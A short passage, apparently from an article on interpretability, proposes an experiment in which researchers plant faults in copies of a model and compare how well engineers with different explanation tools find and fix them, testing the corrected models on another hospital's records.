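Testing whether the explanations help auditors requires a different experiment. Researchers could plant known faults in some copies of a model and leave others intact. They would give some engineers field edits and attribution scores, and give others the same tools plus a feature dictionary, then count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent. The engineers would then correct the models, and the researchers would test the corrected models on records from another hospital.
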